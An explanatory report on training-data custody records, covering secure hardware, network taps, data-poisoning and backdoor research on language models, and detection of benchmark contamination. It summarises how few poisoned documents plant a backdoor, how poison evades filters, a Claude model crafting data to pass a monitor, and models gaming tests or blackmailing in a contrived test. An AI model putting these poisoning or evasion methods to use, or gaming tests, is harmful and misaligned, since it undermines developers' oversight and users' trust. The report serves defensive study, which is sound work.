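Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the program, runs it and signs a statement about what it ran, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A training program run this way could reject any batch without a Merkle path to the published root, then sign a hash of the final weights. This method would cover every training step, and Xia and colleagues describe such hardware as fast.

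The auditor then has to trust the chip's maker and design. Anyone who extracts a signing key can sign false statements about any run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies make these chips, which is a problem for a treaty between states that distrust each other's suppliers. They expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years.

A signed statement also covers only what the program checked. Akgül and colleagues warn that secure hardware can't settle disputes about which data a developer used without other supporting records. Secure hardware could supply one such record. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) says it can show that a program fetched a page from a particular site, which a crawler's own log can't prove.

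Evidence collected by an outside auditor would depend less on the developer's equipment. Large training runs use many machines that constantly exchange intermediate results. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor attaches its own device, a network tap, to the cables between these machines and hashes the traffic. The developer then has to produce a training history that matches the hashed traffic, which it can't alter afterward. The hashes serve the same purpose as the Hinton laboratory's database, which the chemists could not edit. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also makes taps the default way to capture evidence. Its preferred method is to check samples of the evidence on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a later alternative.

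A tap records only the traffic on the cables it is attached to, so it misses traffic inside a machine and can't detect that the developer trained a first version in another building. The auditor also has to know that customers are using the certified model. Every method here applies to a particular set of weights, and a developer could certify one set and put another online.

### Frontier scale and reinforcement learning

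The largest model Liu and Sharma tested is about 200 times smaller than the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and they used two processors, while Meta used 16,384. Their method adds less overhead when processors spend much of their time waiting for each other, so it might stay tolerable at that size, but they haven't measured it.

Exact repetition also gets harder as models grow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that making every calculation repeatable adds 1.6% to 8.2% overhead, based on a 7-billion-weight model on eight processors. Developers often split single layers of a large model across several processors, and the standard way to make that repeatable would reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. The estimate of 2% to 10% excludes this slowdown, pending a faster method. Faulty chips also occasionally produce wrong results without warning, and an auditor would need to distinguish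 such an error from a false training step.

The design doesn't yet cover training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many of the largest current models work this way.

Reinforcement learning is harder to document in a custody record because the model generates much of the data during training. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this among their open problems. Liu and Sharma's system should in principle handle the training updates, since it accepts any self-contained procedure, but they tested it only on ordinary training with text.

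Even a perfect proof of the updates would not verify the attempts and scores used to compute them. The auditor would still need evidence that the stated version of the model wrote each attempt and that the stated grader scored it. If the developer put the 500 test questions among the tasks and gave the grader the answers, the model could learn the answers from the scores alone. A search of the recorded text for the official answers might then find matches only in the model's own attempts.

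## Using custody records against poisoning

Even a perfect proof of training would tell an auditor only that the developer used the 1,000,000 recorded documents and nothing else. If an attacker wrote 250 of them, the proof would still be valid. Many attackers aim to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. How much a custody record helps depends on how the poison gets in:

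| Route | What a custody record offers |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces a file after collection, or an image at an expired web address | The hash no longer matches, so the developer can reject the file |
| An engineer or contractor slips files into the corpus | The files have no signed entry, or have one that names the culprit |
| Someone edits a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot | The hash matches the poisoned text, though the age of the edit is a warning |
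| Someone posts a comment on a real web page | An accurate entry for a hostile text |
| A supplier has a model write slanted training examples | A clue, if the record includes the model's instructions |
| The developer starts from a model that already has a backdoor | Nothing, unless the record covers that model too |

In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can each lead a coding agent to run an attacker's program.

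### How few documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure the percentage, which made large models look safer because 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

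The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack's success.

This weakens caps on each supplier's share of the corpus, a defence that a manifest makes easy. In the example corpus, a 0.1% cap allows a supplier 1,000 documents, four times as many as the attack needed. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, it allows 10 million. Restricting who may add data is more useful than limiting how much each supplier adds.

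Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoor behaviours, and did not test whether these survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them, a switch from English to German.

Researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic have since studied a more dangerous behaviour, according to the Chinese news report *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (凤凰网, 2026). They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models with up to 4 billion weights, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. When the trigger was present, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, the chance on a single attempt would be about 8%. The poisoned share was about 600 times larger than the smallest that worked for Souly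 and colleagues, so it remains unclear whether 250 documents could plant a backdoor that lasts.

### Hostile comments on genuine pages

An attacker doesn't need to own a website or break into one to put text on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on an ordinary web page would end up in a training corpus. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Multiplying the three gives

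0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of pages. To get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate is rough. The researchers posted nothing on real sites, some sites with comments may block bots, and another developer's filters could let through more or less. The same analysis ruled out online adverts as a route, because their text doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers extract.

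Poisoning affected finished models less than its ease of entry suggests. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Backdoors may last longer than these preferences because ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it.

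A custody record can preserve the information a filter needs, though it can't identify such a comment as poison. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from articles and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, both of which require the raw page. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text, which requires dated earlier copies. If 3.4% of the 700,000 crawled pages have comments, about 23,800 pages need this treatment. Deleting all comments would be easier, but it would also remove most of what people write on forums.

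### Poison that no single document reveals

The brand comments mention the brand, but in subliminal learning a model acquires a trait from text unrelated to that trait. For example, a model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on the lists starts to like owls too. In the original experiments this worked only if both models came from the same base model, so a developer could avoid it by using a different base model.

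In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a version that crosses between model families. They had a model write short answers to a standard set of 52,000 instructions while secretly favouring a target, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target. The remaining answers looked ordinary, but other models trained on them still began to name the target as their favourite. This happened to GPT-4.1 when it was trained on answers written by Google's Gemma 3.

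The tests covered 11 defences, one of which only deleted a random tenth of the data for comparison. The filters in the main tests caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same as the share of clean examples they removed by mistake. One filter was a language model given an exact description of how the attack worked and what its target was. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

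| Target | Random tenth deleted | Filter that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped the Stalin attack on a smaller model, but not the other three attacks. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything. All the answers were short, so the results might differ for longer texts.

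This attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because their trigger phrase never appeared in clean text, whereas this attack planted a general preference, which clean answers directly compete with. The result suggests that adding clean data should help against this kind of poison.

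Adding clean data to a poisoned set can strengthen the poison's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 number lists written by another model that had been told to answer in German. Every request for these lists mentioned the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists whose requests mentioned other names or none, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

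Their explanation is a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts how strongly to show the trait as

trait = a · task + b · trigger

where "task" is 1 for requests for numbers, and "trigger" is 1 when the name appears. Every poisoned example has both, so the data shows only that a + b = 1, and training tends to assign the trait to the task. A clean example has the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, which means that a = 0 and therefore b = 1. The clean data has taught the model that the name is what matters.

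The same thing happened with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model gaming its tests, paired with an instruction to do so. When these poisoned examples made up a fifth of the training data, the model gave misaligned answers under that instruction 15.7% of the time. When it was trained on the poisoned examples alone, the rate was 6.7%, about the same as before training. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones.

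Testing each delivery separately therefore isn't enough. One supplier's 5,000 lists and an honest supplier's 100,000 could each pass every test, yet a model trained on both would have a backdoor. A custody record should state which deliveries went into each training run and in what proportions, so that an auditor can test the same mixture.

### Recording which model wrote the text

If nobody can find the poison by reading the documents, knowing who wrote them becomes more valuable. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, by Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind, gives some direct evidence. They traced two odd traits of a partly trained Gemini model, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote its fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples left the traits in place, but having a different model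 answer the same prompts eliminated the traits. A developer can make that swap only if it knows which model wrote which answers.

In Phantom Transfer, however, Gemma 3 wrote both the poisoned answers and the clean ones used for comparison. It wrote the poisoned answers under a hidden instruction, so a record of only the model's name and version would be identical for both sets and would not have exposed the attack. The prompt in the record must therefore include any standing instructions that the supplier gave the model.

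A dishonest supplier would leave the instruction out of the record. A signature from the model's provider, covering both the output and the complete prompt, would expose the omission. But if the supplier ran an open model on its own computers, the only available signature would be the supplier's. The supplier could also fine-tune the model to favour the target and then use an innocent prompt, so the record needs a hash of the model's weights too. Rerunning some of the prompts wouldn't show whether the record is accurate, because outputs vary between runs even when the supplier is honest, and nobody can see the bias in a single answer.

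A record of which model generated the documents is therefore useful when someone other than the supplier can confirm the instructions it was given, or when the developer has good reason to trust whoever ran it. The simplest way to meet the second condition is for the developer to generate the 50,000 model-written documents itself. The developer would still depend on the model's maker, who could have trained the bias into the model.

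### Recalling 250 documents

Suppose a publisher of software manuals supplied 10,000 of the 200,000 licensed documents. After release, a user reports that the model recommends an unsafe command whenever a question includes a certain product code. An engineer searches the corpus for the product code and finds it in 250 documents, all from this publisher.

If the stored files no longer match the hashes that both sides signed at delivery, someone altered them while the developer held them. If they match, the publisher can compare the files with its originals to find out whether someone broke into its systems or an author wrote the poisoned passage.

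The developer should withdraw all 10,000 documents, because whoever altered 250 may have altered others in ways that a search can't find. It should also withdraw the 30 model-written documents whose prompts included one of the 250. Suppose the developer has trained five models on versions of the corpus. All five used some licensed text, but only two used this publisher's manuals.

| | With per-item records | With one label for all licensed text | With no source records |
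|---|---|---|---|
| Documents to remove | 10,030 | 200,000 | The 250, plus any others a search finds |
| Share of the corpus lost | 1% | 20% | At least 0.025% |
| Text that a model wrote from the bad documents | 30, found through their prompts | Found only if it repeats the product code | Found only if it repeats the product code |
| Models to retrain | 2 | 5 | 5, unless tests can clear some |
| Main remaining risk | Another supplier was involved | Another source was involved | The publisher's other 9,750 documents |

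The right-hand column loses the least data but leaves the most risk. Deleting the whole corpus would remove the risk, but nobody would accept losing all the data.

Per-item records do little to reduce the computation needed for each retraining. At 100 documents a step, one pass through the remaining 989,970 documents takes about 9,900 steps instead of 10,000. The developer could save work by restarting from a checkpoint made before the model was trained on any of the bad documents. But if the 250 bad documents were in random positions, the first would appear around step 40 on average. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the chance that the first checkpoint comes before all of them is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%.

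The order of the data can change this. If the developer left the manuals until the last tenth of training and logged which documents were in each batch, it could restart at step 9,000 and save 90% of the work. If the 250 documents were instead spread evenly through training, restarting around step 3,900 would be risky. The model would have seen about 98 of them by then, and although 100 were too few for Souly and colleagues' attack, another attack might need fewer.

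Repairing a model is cheaper than retraining it and sometimes works. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that fine-tuning misaligned models on good examples usually reduced misalignment to a low level, whatever data had caused it. A developer would not need source records for that repair. Backdoors are harder to repair. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by adjusting the models' internal activity. Their main method did no better than random adjustments. An adjustment based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

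A recall also has to cover text written by the two affected models. If the developer used one of them to write training examples for a sixth model, subliminal learning could pass on a trait even if no example contains the product code.

### The case for filters and audits

A critic could reasonably argue that developers should spend their money on checking content and testing models. A filter works on both the undocumented pages from 2019 and new ones, and it doesn't depend on suppliers telling the truth. Filters also do well against many known attacks. Before testing their own attack, Draganov and colleagues tried their filters on older ones. The word-frequency filter and the language-model filter each found every example containing an inserted nonsense trigger. On a dataset with poison hidden in questions about Israeli dishes, the word-frequency filter found nothing, but a language model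 that had been told about the attack found every poisoned example.

These successes depend partly on the attacker not preparing for the filter. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The researchers describe the setup as deliberately one-sided, and such monitors are one of several defences at Anthropic. A real supplier might get some of the same practice by resubmitting rejected deliveries. A custody record can reveal this if the developer logs rejected deliveries as well as accepted ones.

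Custody records can also make statistical tests for poisoning more useful. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, proved that, under their definitions, an attack that works must leave a detectable difference between poisoned and clean data. Their test requires a source that was clean at some earlier time, and a dated archive of past deliveries could supply the earlier data for comparison. The test is guaranteed only to do better than guessing, although it performed well in experiments on images. It checks whether a source has been attacked, which is easier than finding the bad items in it.

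Audits of the finished model can catch poisoning that the filters miss. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, a judge that asked models about their favourite things noticed something odd in every model with a general pro-Reagan bias, but also in 30% of the clean controls. The same questions worked much less well when the bias had a trigger. Reese and colleagues report that the most successful approach in the US intelligence programme was trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to find the input that sets off its backdoor. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster but lost much of its power on large models.

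Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have also had some success in finding the causes of faults. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, one of them traced unprompted replies in Russian to malformed fine-tuning data, according to the research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*. In a separate test, auditing agents using the tool found the cause of a model's planted fault without seeing the model's training data. The tool sometimes makes up details, so its findings are best treated as leads. An auditor who suspects a fault in the fine-tuning data still needs the custody record to find out who supplied the data and which other models used it.

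An audit can also miss a backdoor if it comes too early. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, trained a model to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the backdoor worked in at most 0.2% of attempts, so an audit at that stage would probably have missed it. The tool always gave correct answers, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using it. The backdoor's success rate then rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on new ones. Auditors based on language models had a precision of 4.5%, so more than 95 of every 100 alarms were false.

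Zhang also used the tool's replies during training to make the model prefer certain brands, and the preferences remained even when the model no longer called the tool. Like the model's own attempts, those replies are produced only during training, so the developer has to log them as they arrive and record the name of whoever runs the tool, as it would for any other supplier.

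## Keeping test questions out of training data

A test is useful only if its questions stay out of the training corpus, so its keeper has a different concern from a developer investigating how a poisoned document got in. For the 500 test questions, custody means a record of everyone who could have read them since the first draft, along with the developer's evidence about what it trained on. An auditor needs both because an access log can't show what a reader did with a copy, and the developer's proof of exclusion covers only the data in its own records.

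Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions unaided but has memorised the forty that the crawler found on a forum. It gets 276 of the other 460 right and all forty of the leaked ones, so it scores 63.2% instead of 60%. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measured this effect in 47 public models and found that it was mostly uniform, so it rarely changed their ranking. A customer choosing between models can therefore usually rely on the ranking, but the inflation still matters to a regulator whose rules apply above a fixed score.

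### From first draft to retirement

The keeper's log has to cover the whole life of the test, because a question can leak at any stage.

| Stage | How a question can leak | What the keeper records |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The author borrows it from an old exam, or drafts it with a chatbot whose provider keeps conversations | Author, date, sources and software used |
| Review | A reviewer keeps a copy or discusses it with a colleague | Each reviewer and the version they read |
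| Sealing | Someone keeps an unencrypted backup | Merkle root, outside timestamp, holders of the keys |
| Release to evaluators | The questions pass through the developer's servers | Each recipient, the model's version, and the terms for deleting logs |
| Scoring | Detailed results give away answers | Every attempt and what the keeper reported back |
| Retirement | Publication puts the questions into the next web crawl | The date, and which models took the test before it |

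Release is the hardest stage to control. An evaluator can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but most leading models run only on their developers' servers. To test one of those, the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer, which may have all 500 questions in its logs after the first run. The logs won't contain the official answers, but the developer could hire experts to work them out.

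The first run is therefore the least likely to be contaminated. The developer can make its result more convincing by giving an outside party a hash of the model's weights before the questions arrive. The hash shows that the developer finished the model before receiving these questions, but the auditor still needs evidence that the server used those weights.

Scores can also leak answers. Suppose a test has 500 questions with four options each, and the keeper reports the exact total for any set of answers. A developer could submit one full set and then change one answer at a time. If the total rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, two options remain, and the developer can find the right one with one more submission. At most 1,001 submissions would reveal all 500 answers. The keeper can prevent this by limiting submissions and rounding the totals.

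### What each control proves

| Control | What it can prove | Whom the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marker string in every file | A model that recites the string has probably seen a document containing it | Developers to filter for it, and anyone who copies a question to keep it |
| Encrypted file | A crawler that took the file got no readable questions from it | Everyone with the password |
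| Private test set | Only the people in the access log were given the questions | The keeper and everyone in the log |
| Test run by a third party | The developer did not grade its own model | The third party, and also the developer if the model runs on its servers |
| Secure hardware | The stated weights answered the sealed questions | The chip's maker, and whoever inspected the program |
| Freshly written questions | The questions did not exist when the developer finished the model | The dates, and the authors not to reuse old material |

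A marker string, usually called a canary string, is a long random code included with test questions so that developers can find them and filter them out of training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* credits the makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, with pioneering the idea in 2022. The filter misses questions that someone has copied to a forum without the code. A model's ability to recite the code is also weak evidence of contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B could both recite BIG-bench's string, but they may have learned it from a page that discussed the string and contained no test questions.

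Encrypting a test file keeps crawlers from reading it even if the password is printed next to the link, since crawlers don't normally enter passwords. It doesn't stop people from posting the decrypted questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that new tests are soon copied to repositories, forums and other datasets.

Secure hardware helps when the evaluator wants to keep the questions secret and the developer the model's weights. Both send their files encrypted, and the processor releases only the score and a signed statement with hashes of both files. A badly written program could still leak the questions, and a frontier model needs many processors, all of which would have to be secure.

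Writing test questions after a model is finished gives the best protection against training on the test. The model can't have trained on those questions, even if the developer's records are incomplete. However, an author may unknowingly rewrite an old problem that the model did train on.

Good new questions are also expensive, so fresh tests tend to be small. The second batch of First Proof, a series of research-level mathematics problems, had only ten. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of them basically right. A score of 60% on ten questions has a standard error of about 15 percentage points from chance alone, compared with about 2 points on 500 questions.

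### Sequestered data in face recognition and medicine

Other fields have for years tested systems on sequestered data, which developers never receive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs an ongoing evaluation of face-recognition software. Companies submit compiled programs, and the institute runs them on its own computers against collections such as visa photographs and police mugshots. It publishes the error rates but not the images, and it limits how often a company can submit.

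The arrangement works because companies trust a government laboratory with their programs. A frontier developer would have to hand over weights that are expensive to produce and that rivals would like to steal. It would probably agree only if the laboratory had very good security or the test ran on secure hardware.

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a US collection of scans, releases most of its images to researchers and holds back a portion for independent testing. It assigns scans by patient, so a developer can't train a model on one scan of a patient and test it on another. A text test needs a similar rule that keeps every draft, translation and variant of a question together in either the released set or the held-back set.

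The US Food and Drug Administration's 2012 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in scans covers the reuse of test images. The agency asks companies that want to reuse a set of images to keep it away from the people who develop the algorithm and to tell them only summary results. It also asks for a log of every access, with the person, the test conditions and the results. An organization that keeps AI tests could adopt this log almost unchanged.

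### Why exact matching misses copies

An exclusion proof from a sorted Merkle tree shows only that a question's exact file is absent from the training data. The data could still contain a reworded version, a Chinese translation, or a forum thread that explains why the answer to question 212 is C without quoting the question.

Developers search for overlapping passages instead of whole files. They commonly use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) split each test item into 8-grams and removed items with a contamination score above 0.7. About 10% of the items in the translation tests it examined exceeded that limit, mostly because the corpus contained the source sentence or its translation, but not both.

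Rewording defeats these searches easily. In one school mathematics problem, a woman's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". A version in which they "produce 16 eggs each day", with similar changes elsewhere, has no run of ten words in common with the original. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods of finding copies on 100 matching and 100 unrelated pairs of questions. The table gives their F1 scores for US history, where 1 is perfect, 0 means the method found no copies, and random guessing gets 0.5.

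| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity of meaning, English model | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Similarity of meaning, multilingual model | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Similarity search, then a language model as judge | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The two middle methods turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then flag pairs whose numbers are close. Their results depend heavily on the cut-off for closeness, and the best cut-off varies by subject. The last method uses the numbers only to find the closest training texts for each question, and GPT-4 then decides whether they match. If GPT-4 reads the 100 closest texts for each of the 500 questions, it examines 50,000 pairs, which is feasible.

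Reworded copies of test questions raise scores almost as much as exact copies. Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its score rose from 54.8 to at least 85.9. They also searched a training set that an OpenAI model had written and found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding test. The 50,000 model-written documents in the example corpus therefore need the same search as the crawled pages, even though no person copied anything into them.

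Newer work suggests that reworded test questions are common in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They covered a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the later training data, looking for "semantic duplicates", training examples that teach a model enough to solve a test question. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of simple programming, and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition. They then applied several model makers' filters to these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

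These removal rates probably make the filters look worse than they are, because Olmo's makers had already filtered out the easier cases. The definition is also broad. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions. It's debatable whether learning this from ordinary code counts as cheating.

The judge made mistakes too. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that people had labelled as equivalent or exact, but when one problem was only part of the other, it missed 30.4% of CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of MBPP pairs. It wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, a search of 50,000 pairs could produce about 2,700 false positives, so Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs.

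The study's most worrying result is that training on some of a test's questions can raise scores on the others. The researchers fine-tuned models on data in which four in every 10,000 examples were reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. This was about the rate they estimated for real data. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions the models had not seen in any form. In the study's other fine-tuning experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests. If a keeper publishes half of the 500 questions and hides the rest, training on the published half could therefore raise scores on the hidden half too.

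Sometimes a simple search for exact copies would have been enough to find test questions in training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Olmo's makers had reported ZebraLogic scores and have since corrected the error. Outsiders could catch it only because the training data was public.

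Checking whether a secret training corpus contains questions from a secret test requires comparing the two. If the test's keeper gives the developer the questions to search for, the developer sees the test. An auditor could instead run the search on the developer's premises. The certificates in Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses system let the keeper search for hashed passages without the developer's help, but the search finds only exact wording.

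### Looking for the test in the model

An auditor without access to the training data can still test the model for signs that it was trained on the test questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with a known rate of false alarms, at least in theory. A model trained on a test file may assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in other orders. If the makers shuffled the questions before publishing them, there is no reason to expect this from a model that wasn't trained on the file.

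The auditor divides the file into groups of neighbouring questions. For each group i, the auditor computes

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the text. For a model that never saw the file, these differences should average about zero. A standard statistical test then gives a p-value, the chance of getting an average at least this high by luck.

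To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. For every set included at least ten times, the p-value was below one in ten billion. For the three sets included once, it was between 0.16 and 0.48, which is no evidence of contamination. Detection became fairly reliable at about four copies. They also checked several public models on eight tests and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001, was for Mistral-7B on a science test, but they warned that one such result among so many could be chance.

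*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to multilingual tests and flagged every model it checked except the base version of Gemma. That conclusion depends on the test questions having been in random order. XQuAD, one of the tests it flagged, has several questions about each paragraph. If the published file keeps those questions together, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. The keeper of the 500 questions should therefore shuffle them before sealing and record the shuffle.

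The ordering test would probably miss the leak in the example, because the forum post has only forty of the 500 questions, in whatever order the poster chose, and the crawler may have found it only once. Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single copy barely affected scores, so some leaks their method misses may be fairly harmless. But people who discuss a test online tend to repeat its questions, so the training data may contain more than one copy.

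Many other methods compare how a model treats questions it may have seen with how it treats similar ones it can't have seen. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how large a leak has to be before such a comparison can detect it. Let m be the number of questions, and let e be the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detection with 5% false alarms, the leaked share has to be at least about

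α = 2.486 / (e·√m)

For 500 questions and e = 1, the smallest detectable leak is 11%, or 56 questions. With a weaker detector, at e = 0.5, it is 111 questions. To detect a leak of 40, the auditor would need e of about 1.4. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes plenty of unseen questions for comparison, and Shihab and colleagues found it unreliable when the number of questions was small. But it shows why "we found no evidence of contamination" means little unless the auditor also states how large a leak the method could have found. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits reached the right answer.

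A developer can also make it harder to detect that a model was trained on test questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on test questions with worked answers. Given one seen and one unseen question, several simple detectors picked out the seen one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions made the detectors less accurate, but the model still scored about five points higher than one trained through the same stages on clean data only. When the team contaminated an advanced reasoning model in its last stage of training, nearly all the detectors did little better than guessing.

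Some commercial models don't respond in the way contamination detectors need. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) asked models to continue a document from a test and examined the wording of their replies. More than 92% of replies from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were in the voice of an assistant instead of continuing the text, so the study did not treat the two models' scores as evidence of contamination.

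### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved slightly more than 25% of them, while other leading models had solved less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test. Fortune (2025) reported that the contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier, and that a contractor complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it.

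Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see both the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50, still unfinished at the time, for which it would get only the problems. According to a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI and OpenAI had a verbal agreement not to use the material in training.

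Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders have no access log or training record to check, and a verbal agreement is hard to audit. A developer can also benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the model version that scores best or by commissioning similar practice problems, and an exclusion proof would not reveal either.

The 50 problems with hidden solutions offer a partial check. If a model did much better on the other 250, this would suggest that access had helped. But a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, so a modest advantage would be hard to distinguish from chance. A dated list of the OpenAI staff who opened the files would have helped more, especially if it showed that nobody on the training team had opened them.

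### OpenAI and SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from an older benchmark. Each task gives the model a description of a real bug in public software, and hidden tests check its fix. The bugs and their original fixes are on GitHub, where many AI developers collect training data.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and advised others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct repair, and another model checked that GPT-5 did not reveal too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's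 ID number.

This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks affected.

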